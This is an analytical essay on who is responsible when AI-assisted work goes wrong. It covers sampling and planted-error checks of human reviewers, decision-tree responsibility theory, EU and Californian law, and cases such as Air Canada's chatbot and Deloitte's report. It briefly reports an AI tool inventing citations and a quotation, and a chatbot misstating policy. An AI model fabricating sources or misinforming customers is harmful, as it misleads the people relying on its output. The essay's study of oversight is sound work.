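In a firm that already uses an assistant, how often reviewers change its drafts is weak evidence of how well they check them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer may make few edits because the model is accurate or because the reviewer is not looking closely. A disagreement also doesn't prove that the AI made an error. In one study that compared AI and human readings of hospital records, the humans were wrong in nearly half the cases where the two differed.

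Planting errors, as the trials did, is more informative. Suppose the law firm adds 20 bad revisions to the paralegal's work over a month and she catches 12. Her catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Even this rough result would show that the firm cannot treat her approval as a guarantee.

The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones and should include omissions. Somebody must keep a list of them and remove any that the paralegal misses before the contract leaves the firm. She should know that the firm runs these tests and that it is testing the arrangement. If the firm used the results only to discipline her, it would be blaming her for a fault in its own design.

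### What a sample can catch

Some reviewers never see most of the output. The hospital staff, for example, read only a selection of the automatic messages sent to discharged patients. A coordinator there might have a duty to ensure that patients do not receive wrong instructions, and one can calculate whether reading a sample is enough to meet it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital sends 200 AI-written letters a day and 1% of them are wrong. That makes about 14 wrong letters among the 1,400 sent each week. The coordinator picks 20 letters a week at random and reads them.

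Each letter has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of meeting even one wrong letter. In general, the chance of meeting at least one wrong letter among n letters is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be 299. At three minutes a letter, that is 15 hours of reading every week. (The formula treats the letters as an endless supply. For a fixed pile of 1,400 with exactly 14 wrong letters, 269 would be enough, which saves only an hour and a half.)

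The coordinator may also read a wrong letter without noticing the error. The last column shows how far the chances fall if they notice only half the errors they read.

| Letters read each week | Reading time | Chance of meeting a wrong letter | Chance of noticing one, if the reader spots half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 18% | 10% |
| 66 | 3.3 hours | 48% | 28% |
| 299 | 15 hours | 95% | 78% |

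The middle row uses the proportion of notes checked in a real project. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 clinic notes over two months and evaluated 356 (4.7%) of them for safety. If 1% of notes were wrong, a random sample of 356 would have a 97% chance of including at least one wrong note. Checking 4.7% of the hospital's weekly letters means checking only 66, which gives about an even chance at the same error rate. The number of letters checked matters much more here than the percentage, so a policy of "checking 5%" means little without the total number of letters.

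Even a coordinator who reads 299 letters will see only about three of the 14 wrong ones on average. The other 11 reach patients unread, and if letters are sent before the coordinator reads them, the three reach patients as well. Checking every letter would take 70 hours a week, or about two full-time staff, who would have to read each letter before it went out. The duty to prevent wrong letters therefore fails the realizability test, because the coordinator cannot observe most of the letters and cannot stop one that the software has already sent.

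A sample can support a different duty, that of checking whether the software is getting worse. If the coordinator recognises every error and finds none in 299 letters, that would be good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. Finding none in 20 letters would be consistent with an error rate of almost 14%, or about 28 wrong letters a day. A coordinator who reads 20 letters a week and reports no errors may be right about those 20, while the hospital's managers take the report as assurance about all 1,400.

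## Testing whether anyone could have prevented the outcome

Suppose the hospital gives up sampling and hires two pharmacists to read every letter before it goes out. Both can recognise a wrong dose and have time to look for one. To avoid delays, the hospital lets either of them send a letter without waiting for the other. If a letter with a wrong dose then reaches a patient, neither pharmacist could have stopped it alone, because the other could still have sent it.

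An analyst can find faults like this by drawing the approval process as a decision tree and looking for bad outcomes that no single person could have prevented. Analysts who draw the same tree will get the same answer, though they may well disagree about how to draw it.

### Drawing the tree

The analyst first decides which endings count as bad, then draws a point for every decision, in the order people make them, with a branch for each available action. The assistant's output also gets a point, because a sound letter and a faulty one lead to different endings, but no party controls that point. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) also allows such points and treats them as moves by nature or the environment.

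A person is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it happened and they had, at some point along the way, a plan that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, base this on a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Their way of finding the responsible people works backwards from the endings. For each person in turn, the analyst does the following:

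1. Mark every good ending.
2. Mark a point where this person decides if at least one of its branches leads to a marked point.
3. Mark a point where anyone or anything else decides only if all its branches lead to marked points.
4. Hold this person responsible for a bad ending if the path to it passes through a marked point.

In Naumov and Tao's main example, the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have prevented the bill's failure by signing it, and Congress could have prevented it by overriding the veto, so both are responsible. The responsibility gap is the set of bad outcomes for which nobody is responsible under this test, and a process with no such outcomes is gap-free.

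The procedure assumes that every branch in the tree is a real option. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) draws a tree for the death of Elaine Herzberg, in which the safety driver can stop the car or leave control to the autopilot, and the autopilot can stop or hand control back. The driver then has a second chance to stop. Under this tree the driver is responsible, but the car handed over control only a few seconds before the collision, and the tree doesn't show how much time the driver had to stop. An analyst should therefore use the realizability test to check that the person could realistically take a branch before drawing it.

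### Someone who can decide alone

The pharmacists must let sound letters through as well as stop bad ones. Withholding a sound letter is also a bad ending, because the patient may stop taking a drug too early. In separate work the same year, Naumov and Tao proved which processes are gap-free, meaning that every ending has a responsible person, whichever way the decision goes. According to *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), they showed that if everyone knows all the earlier decisions, a process is gap-free exactly when every path includes a step at which one person can secure either outcome alone. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship, because the earlier steps in effect choose who will decide.

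Such a person is enough because, whatever happened, they could have secured the opposite. The half of the theorem that is harder to prove is that if even one path lacks such a person, the tree contains an ending that nobody could have prevented.

The launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles, as Naumov describes it, fails this condition. The President authorises a launch, and two officers must then turn two keys, six feet apart, at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. But nobody can ensure a launch alone. If the President gives a legitimate order and neither officer turns a key, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the failure, not even an officer who refused, because the other might have refused too. This gap is reasonable to accept for nuclear weapons, since a mistaken launch would be much worse than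 a missed one, but a hospital has less reason to treat its two errors so differently.

### Four ways to approve a letter

In the simplest process, one pharmacist can tell a faulty letter from a sound one and decides alone whether to send it. She could have withheld any faulty letter that went out and sent any sound letter that was held back. She is therefore responsible for both kinds of error, so the process has no responsibility gap.

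Now suppose the screen doesn't show the patient's prescriptions, so she cannot tell which letters are faulty. Naumov discusses a similar problem in a 2017 council election in Northumberland, England, where two candidates tied and drew straws for the seat. The loser could have won by drawing the other straw, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for losing. When people lack information, Naumov therefore holds a person responsible only if they knew which action would have prevented the outcome.

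The pharmacist passes this stricter test for faulty letters, because she knows withholding every letter would keep the faulty ones from patients. She also passes it for withheld letters, because she knows sending every letter would prevent that error. But she knows of no action that handles both kinds of letter correctly. If the bad outcome is "a letter handled wrongly", nobody is responsible for it.

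The answer therefore depends on how the analyst words the outcome. Mohsen and Naumov address the same difficulty with an example in which factories must each dump waste into one of two lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. A factory can always spare one lake by endangering the other. They count the death of fish in either lake as the harm, so moving the damage to the other lake doesn't count as preventing it. A hospital should likewise count either error as the harm. Otherwise the pharmacist will count as responsible in the tree because she could have withheld everything, a policy the hospital would never let her follow.

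The third process has two pharmacists who can both recognise faulty letters. They decide at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. If either can send a letter alone, neither can stop the other from sending one, so nobody is counterfactually responsible when a faulty letter goes out. Both are responsible if a sound letter isn't sent, since either could have sent it. If the hospital requires both signatures instead, each pharmacist is responsible for a faulty letter that goes out and neither is responsible for a sound one that doesn't, as with the missile keys.

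In the fourth process, three clinicians vote at the same time and the majority decides. Under the definition, a member is responsible for an error only if they could have prevented it however the others voted. No single vote can guarantee either result, so no member is responsible for either error. This is true even of a two-to-one vote, where either member of the majority would have changed the result by voting differently.

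| Process | Faulty letter sent | Sound letter withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist who can tell them apart | The pharmacist | The pharmacist |
| One pharmacist who cannot | The pharmacist, but nobody if both errors count together | The pharmacist, but nobody if both errors count together |
| Either of two can send | Nobody | Both |
| Both must sign | Both | Nobody |
| Majority of three | Nobody | Nobody |

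Having people decide in a known order often helps, because whoever decides later knows more. Give-way signs do this for drivers at a junction. If the first pharmacist decides before the second and either can send, the tree for a faulty letter looks like this:

```
First pharmacist
├── sends ──────► faulty letter goes out (nobody responsible)
└── withholds ──► Second pharmacist
                  ├── sends ──────► faulty letter goes out (second responsible)
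                  └── withholds ──► letter stays in
```

The order has closed only one of the two gaps. Jiang and Naumov give an example where the remaining gap is serious. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board usually decides first. The governor cannot overrule the board's refusal, but can still refuse clemency if the board agrees to it. So when the board turns down an innocent prisoner, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution. If the governor decided first, the same gap would arise when the governor refused.

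### Other grounds for responsibility

Most people would hold the board responsible for the execution, and a pharmacist responsible for sending a faulty letter. Being able to prevent an outcome is only one reason to hold someone responsible, and the research on decision processes describes several others.

One, called responsibility for "seeing to it", applies to a person whose action made the outcome certain. The board saw to the execution when it refused, and a pharmacist who can send letters alone does the same by sending a faulty one. Naumov counts someone as responsible on either ground. Another, best-effort responsibility, applies to people who passed up the action that would have done most to avoid the harm. Mohsen and Naumov explain it with three people who vote unanimously by paper ballot to kill a cat. None of them could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote made its death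 certain, but each could have voted to spare it.

Applying these grounds to the gaps in the four processes gives a more useful picture. All the decisions here are simultaneous.

| Gap | Who made it certain | Who passed up a better action |
|---|---|---|
| Either can send, and a faulty letter goes out | Anyone who sent it | Anyone who sent it |
| Both must sign, and a sound letter stays in | Anyone who refused | Anyone who refused |
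| The majority decides wrongly | Nobody | Those who voted for the wrong decision |
| The pharmacist cannot tell which letters are faulty | Nobody | Nobody |

Only the last gap remains under all three tests. The pharmacist did not know that her action would lead to an error, and neither of her options was better for every letter. Judging her by probability makes the problem worse, because if 98% of the letters are sound, the action most likely to be right is to send every letter unread. The hardest gap to close therefore comes from what the reviewer can see, and rearranging the approvals does not help close it.

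Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, suggest asking who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. In the tree above, the first pharmacist could not have stopped the faulty letter, but withholding it would have made the second pharmacist responsible if it still went out. She therefore has what they call second-order responsibility. In their example, a conference chair is second-order responsible when nobody reviews a paper because the chair never assigned it. If the chair falls ill and nobody takes over, the gap reappears one level up. An analyst can use the idea to look for the person who designed or assigned the work, but naming someone "responsible for the lack of a responsible person" is a weak answer to give a patient.

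A more basic difficulty for the test is that Frankfurt stated the principle of alternative possibilities in order to attack it. In his best-known kind of example, a man named Black wants Jones to do something and will force him to if he shows signs of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Something similar could happen at the hospital if a pharmacist notices a wrong dose but sends the letter anyway because she wants to go home. Unknown to her, the software automatically sends every letter still waiting at five o'clock. The letter would have reached the patient whatever she did, so she could not have prevented the outcome and did not make it certain. The tree therefore shows a gap, even though she is plainly to blame.

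The test can also identify someone who does not deserve blame. Jiang and Naumov describe how the uncle of one of them braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking his neck. By their definition, the uncle is responsible because he could have avoided the collision by driving on. The lorry driver is not responsible, because such a heavy vehicle could not have stopped in time. They add that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known about the lorry's inertia. Few people would blame him for obeying the light. An analyst should therefore treat a person named on the tree as someone who could have prevented the outcome, and then ask separately whether it was fair to expect them to do so.

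Asking people whether they feel responsible is not a good way to find out whether they could have prevented the outcome. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system limited some of them to a single action, while others could choose from two, four or six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it would not have saved the drone. The researchers arranged the final flight so that every action led to a crash. Participants with one action still felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Pharmacists with a "reject" button may likewise feel responsible even if the button achieves nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

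### When several people are responsible at once

Requiring both signatures creates the opposite problem to a gap. If a faulty letter goes out, two people are responsible, and each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility. They associate it with the bystander effect before the event, in which people who notice a problem leave it to others to act, and with a "circle of blame" afterwards.

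Experiments on people who check automated systems suggest that the loss of effort can be large. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which teams of two detected no more autopilot failures than one person did. In two further studies, of a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation's decisions less often when they worked in pairs. In one of these, pairs did not check significantly more distinct decisions between them than one person did alone. These pairs worked side by side, and pharmacists who sign one after the other might behave differently. Still, the hospital should not assume that a second signature doubles the checking.

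Naumov and Tao prove that if people decide in turn and know all the earlier decisions, a process that avoids diffusion, and so never has two responsible people, must be an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one of them must be able to secure either outcome from the start. The hospital could meet the condition by having a clerk assign each letter to one of the pharmacists, who then decides alone. Exactly one person would be responsible for each letter, whether it was sent or withheld. Nobody would take a second look, but that matters less if the second look was mostly a formality.

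Naumov also proposes removing diffusion by moving control from one party to another. In his tree for the Uber crash, the autopilot and the driver are both responsible. He suggests letting the driver, instead of the autopilot, decide when to hand over control, which would make the driver solely responsible for a collision after the handover. This would simplify the diagram, but it could easily create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If only people count, the original tree had no diffusion to remove, because the autopilot cannot take a share of the blame.

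Mohsen and Naumov, by contrast, treat having several responsible parties as a safety feature. A process has k-oversight if every harmful ending has at least k responsible parties. In one of their examples, six factories discharge waste in turn, each into one of two lakes, and four loads in the same lake kill its fish. One controller decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either controller can keep both lakes safe by spreading its three loads evenly, whatever the other does. If fish die, both controllers could have prevented it, so the process has two-oversight.

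Their main result is that if some division of the decisions makes at least k parties responsible for every harm, then a division among exactly k parties does too. They also give a method that finds such a division or shows that none exists. The method is efficient relative to the size of the diagram, but 20 yes-or-no decisions can produce a diagram with more than a million endings. For processes written as a compact formula, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps belongs to a class of problems for which no efficient method is known. A hospital's approval rules, with perhaps three or four decisions, are small enough that someone examining them can draw the whole diagram by hand.

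Two required signatures already give two-oversight for faulty letters, so a third is not needed for that and would add delay and diffusion. But k-oversight counts only the endings that the analyst has labelled harmful, so two signatures score well if withheld letters don't count. The score also doesn't measure whether either pharmacist reads the letter. Mohsen and Naumov are mainly concerned with teams of AI agents, where a second agent can protect against one that goes wrong. An AI checker might catch faulty letters, but it should not count towards k, because it cannot answer to the patient.

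### A claim that responsibility can become impossible to assign

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that once AI systems are autonomous enough and work in a loop with people, no way of assigning responsibility can meet four basic conditions:

- Only someone whose actions affected the outcome can have a share of responsibility.
- Nobody's share can be larger than their ability to foresee the outcome, measured as a probability.
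- At least one share must be more than trivial.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

They score each AI system's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of people and AI systems in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its results with a probability above 1 − A. The shares then add up to at most

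n × (1 − A)

which falls below 100% when A is greater than 1 − 1/n. In their example of a trading system, the smallest loop has three members and A is 0.70 after an increase in autonomy. The shares add up to at most 3 × 0.30, or 90%, so a tenth of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

The theorem does not apply to most of the office arrangements considered so far, because it requires a loop in which the AI observes people's responses and adapts to them within the same round of decisions. A contract assistant whose suggestions go one way, to a paralegal and then a senior lawyer, is not covered, however autonomous it is. The model also assumes that each AI system's behaviour mixes following human wishes with acting on its own, and that the loop settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the model on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and they say this checks its internal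 consistency, not whether it describes real workplaces.

The second condition causes most of the problems. Suppose a pharmacist sends a letter without reading it, knowing that 2% of letters are faulty, and this one is. She foresaw the error with a probability of 2%, so she can have at most 2% of the responsibility. The other 98% may belong to no one, even though there is no loop and she was simply careless. By the same rule, a drunk driver who had a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting someone could have at most 1% of the responsibility. Ordinarily, we hold people fully responsible for taking a risk they should not have taken, even if the harm was unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that responsibility can always be assigned below their threshold. They avoid this result by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 100%, but the pharmacist's case shows that it can add up to less.

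The step from autonomy to foresight is also doubtful. An AI system's overall results can be easy to foresee even when its individual actions are hard to predict. If a trading loop has a 90% chance of losing money this year, a manager who knows that figure can foresee the loss with 90% confidence, even if she cannot predict any single trade. Yet with A at 0.70, the theorem would limit her foresight to 30%.

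Even below the threshold, assigning all the responsibility may require giving some of it to software. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a clinical loop of one physician and two AI tools, where A is 0.175, and conclude that responsibility can be fully assigned. Under their formula, the physician can take at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so the tools must take at least 17.5%. If only people and organisations can answer for an outcome, the tools' share is a responsibility gap, even though the system counts as safe under the theorem.

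The theorem also leaves out whoever built the loop. For the outcomes on which the proof depends, only members of the loop get a share of responsibility, because the theorem assumes that nobody outside can affect how they behave. A hospital manager who connected the tools, set the physician's workload and could have switched the system off counts as outside the loop, but had more power over the result than anyone in it.

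## Adding suppliers, employers and legal duties

Like the hospital manager, the companies that supply an AI tool can have more control over errors than the person who uses it. An analyst who lists only the tool's users will tend to assign responsibility to them.

None of the five human roles in Mao and colleagues' method covers a supplier, and a manager who sets quotas fits the coordinator's role only loosely. In the law firm, the paralegal makes the last of several decisions, and the earlier ones limit what she can achieve.

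| Who decides | What they decide | Effect on the paralegal's check |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train the model and when to replace it | How many bad clauses reach her, and of what kind |
| Vendor that builds the contract assistant | Whether the screen shows the client's instructions and the legal source | Whether she can recognise a bad clause |
| Law firm's partners | Which contracts go through the assistant | How much a missed clause can cost |
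| Her manager | How many clauses she checks in a day | How long she has for each one |

In *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations*, Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025) argue that language models aggravate the problem of many hands in business. Their approach covers many agents, levels and interactions, so it includes companies as well as individuals and how they affect one another.

It is easy to overlook how the parties' assumptions interact. The vendor's terms call for a professional's review, so the firm's partners conclude that the review will work, while the paralegal assumes that the vendor tested the assistant on contracts like hers. Both rely on something nobody promised. The analyst can record each assumption as a dependency between two parties, then ask the party being relied on whether it knows about the duty and accepts it.

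*Accountability for large language models in health care* describes a case where this would help. A patient follows a chatbot's advice about how urgently to seek care, and is harmed after a late diagnosis. The clinician did not write the advice, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. The institution had approved the chatbot, but for a less risky purpose than the one it ended up serving. Someone needed to be responsible for noticing that change. A clinician who sees one patient at a time might miss it, but the institution could have checked how people were using the chatbot.

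The parties' roles can also overlap. In the furniture shop, the IT department writes the assistant's standing instructions, so the shop helps build the product it uses. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* argues that such overlaps are normal, and would make each party responsible in proportion to its part. That seems fair, but someone has to work out the proportions, and the shop may not know how much of a bad reply came from its instructions and how much from the model.

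### A goal whose holder the law chooses

In an ordinary goal model, the analyst can move a goal from one actor to another until someone can meet it, but the holder of a legal duty is fixed by law. The holder can ask staff or contractors to do the work, but usually remains accountable for it. If the holder cannot meet the duty, the analyst has to find a way to give them more information or control, or advise against using the system.

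Suppose the furniture shop, which operates in the EU, buys a second AI product that ranks job applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies software that answers customers as mainly subject to the EU AI Act's transparency rules, and software that screens CVs as high-risk. The law firm's contract assistant probably isn't high-risk either, so the Act's rules on human oversight would not protect the paralegal.

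The law distinguishes three parties for the ranking product. The model's developer has duties concerning the model. The provider, which puts the finished system on the market under its own name, has duties concerning that system. The deployer, here the shop, uses the system under its own authority. One company can have more than one of these roles.

*Article 14* and *Article 26* of the Act divide the work of human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and lists five things those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The table applies the five abilities to ranking job applicants, and its second and third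 columns give examples of what each ability could require.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the vendor could build | What the shop could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves oddly | Error rates for different kinds of job | Training, and time to look into odd rankings |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the application before the rank | Tests with deliberately wrong rankings |
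| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score measures | An overseer who knows what the job involves |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to move an applicant up or down | A manager who does not penalise overrides |
| Intervene or stop the system | A stop button | Someone on duty who may press it |

Neither the vendor nor the shop can meet the larger goal alone. A well-trained overseer cannot interpret an unexplained score, and an excellent screen does not help someone who has to check 400 applications in a morning. The articles do not limit how many applications an overseer may be given. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, but Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The vendor could therefore supply a stop button, and the shop could name an overseer, without anyone establishing that the overseer can do the job.

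IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams commonly assume an organisation chart is enough to prove human oversight. Better proof would be a record of how many applications each overseer handles, what the screen shows overseers and how often they catch planted errors.

Detailed technical standards might eventually settle some of this. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards they are writing for high-risk systems. It covers quality management at providers.

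The same delay helped to postpone the duties. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates the amendments to July 2026, and they took effect six days before the original deadline of 2 August. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. The analyst should record these dates beside the duties. Neither article binds the shop or its vendor yet in December 2026, but a shop that buys a ranking system now may still be using it when they do.

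#### Becoming the holder by accident

The shop could take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If the shop's personnel manager asked the customer service assistant to rank job applicants, the shop could become responsible for designing the system for effective oversight. It could hardly do that, because it cannot redesign the vendor's software. The practical answer is to stop using the assistant for recruitment.

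A written record of each system's purpose makes such a change easier to notice. IAPP finds that few teams have an approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk. The note also needs an owner who checks it against what staff actually do.

#### Two people for one identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

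This is the approval process in which both must sign. The law accepts losing some correct matches to reduce wrong ones, which makes sense when a wrong match could deprive someone of their liberty. The word "separately" also matters because, in the experiments, people who worked in pairs checked less.

### Who pays when the product is defective

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate people harmed by defective products. The directive applies to software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

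Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary adopted its law a year early. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). An analyst therefore needs to check the national law as well as the directive.

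The directive would help only some of the people in the earlier examples. A patient who took a wrong dose because of an automatic hospital letter could claim against the software's manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, although courts may presume either point in some circumstances, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a defective model caused the problem, its developer might also be liable as the maker of a component, and the patient could then claim the full amount from either company.

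The law firm's client would get nothing under these rules. The directive covers injury and some damage to private property and data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover lost money. The client would have to rely on its contract with the firm or on professional negligence law. ActuIA also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

The directive deals with part of Matthias's argument about lifts that learn. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply because the lift changed in use. Januschewsky adds that a manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates. However, national law may let a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered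 the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The executive stuck on the 34th floor would have no claim under the directive in any case, because he lost only money.

National law still mostly governs claims that depend on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive the liability rules.

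### An airline and its chatbot

Companies sometimes try to hold the software itself responsible. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the trip and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

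Moffatt took his claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. With interest and fees, Moffatt received 812 Canadian dollars.

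When the case is analysed as a list of duties, the main question is who had to make sure the chatbot's answer matched the fare policy. The airline's defence would have given part of that duty to the customer, Moffatt, who could have followed the link and compared the two. Moffatt could see both statements, but he had no way to know which was correct. The tribunal similarly said that customers have no reason to trust one part of a company's website over another. The airline could change both statements and knew its own policy, so it was the only party able to carry out the duty.

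The airline also had a duty to correct the chatbot once it learned of the mistake. In February 2023, a representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline would note the problem so it could update the chatbot. An update would protect later customers, but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal. So nobody who handled his complaint had both the authority and the willingness to honour the chatbot's answer.

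The company was answerable to the customer, so there was no responsibility gap between them. The company may still have had a gap internally, or at least an unassigned duty. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the web team, the fares department or a supplier should have checked the chatbot's answers against the policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the type of chatbot, so it is unclear whether a generative model wrote the answer.

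### Removing one excuse

California has since barred a version of the airline's argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies throughout the supply chain, so neither the vendor nor the shop can use this defense.

AB 316 leaves other defences available. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A claimant also still has to prove the rest of the case. The programmer in Matthias's Mars vehicle example could no longer argue that the vehicle chose its own route, but could still argue that nobody could have predicted the choice. AB 316 therefore removes one source of responsibility gaps but leaves unpredictability, which Matthias thought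 was the most important source.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of an American federal law, would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Because the Act is still a draft, an analyst should not enter its duties in a goal model as though companies already had them.

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance over liability. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends that an organisation divide duties among its senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and settle by contract what it expects from model developers and other suppliers. It also recommends regular audits of whether human approval still works. Of the measures described here, the framework comes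 closest to an analyst's list of responsibilities, but ignoring it breaks no law. In a goal model, its recommendations are therefore ordinary goals, which the analyst can assign to whoever is best able to meet them.

### A consultancy and its client

In 2025, Deloitte wrote a report costing about 440,000 Australian dollars for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report reviewed the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it in July, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

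That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had corrected the report and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used a GPT-4o tool that the department had licensed and hosted on its own cloud account. OpenAI made the model, Microsoft supplied the cloud service, the department provided access and Deloitte wrote the report. The next table reconstructs their duties from these public facts, but the contract may have divided them differently.

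| Duty | Who could carry it out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the tool was suitable for this work | Department and Deloitte | Unclear who decided |
| Check that every source and quotation existed | Deloitte | The check failed or did not happen |
| Tell readers about the use of AI | Deloitte | Only in the corrected version |
| Examine the report before publishing it | Department | It published the errors |
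| Find errors after publication | Nobody known | An outside researcher did it |

Checking the sources was a realizable goal. The original report listed about 140 of them, and at five minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in less than 12 hours. Deloitte had the time and expertise to do this, so the model's opacity does not excuse the errors. The refund put at least part of the cost on the party that could have prevented them. Deloitte was responsible for the failure, so this is not a responsibility gap, though it can look like one if the explanation stops at "the AI made it up".

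The first row is harder. Because the department supplied the tool, Deloitte could have believed that the department had approved it for research, while the department could have believed that Deloitte's experts would decide how to use it. No public evidence shows that either believed this. An analyst should ask about this kind of dependency whenever a client provides the software and a contractor provides the judgement.

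The refund also went to the department, which had published the report. Jobseekers who wanted to know whether they could trust a review of the penalty system received only a corrected reference list. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed, but Rudge thought readers could not rely on recommendations with such a foundation. Even after a refund from Deloitte, only the department could justify to the public its decision to stand by the findings.

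### Paying, preventing and explaining

Liability without fault is designed so that an injured patient can claim compensation without showing who could have prevented the harm. This helps the patient, because finding out may take years. The hospital still needs to find out, because otherwise the next patient may receive the same wrong dose.

Employment law can also compensate the client without preventing the next mistake. In many countries an employer pays for the mistakes its employees make at work, so the client would usually sue the law firm instead of the paralegal. The firm remains largely free to decide whom to blame internally. It could compensate the client, dismiss the paralegal and keep the quota of 200 clauses a day, which would leave the paralegal in Elish's moral crumple zone.

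Contracts can shift the cost again. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a user who accepts a tool's terms takes on responsibility for using it safely, except for serious bugs, and observes that people often accept such terms with little thought. Such a clause may protect the vendor in court, but it does not give the paralegal a legal source on screen. The analyst should treat the clause as evidence of who will pay and still apply the realizability test to the user.

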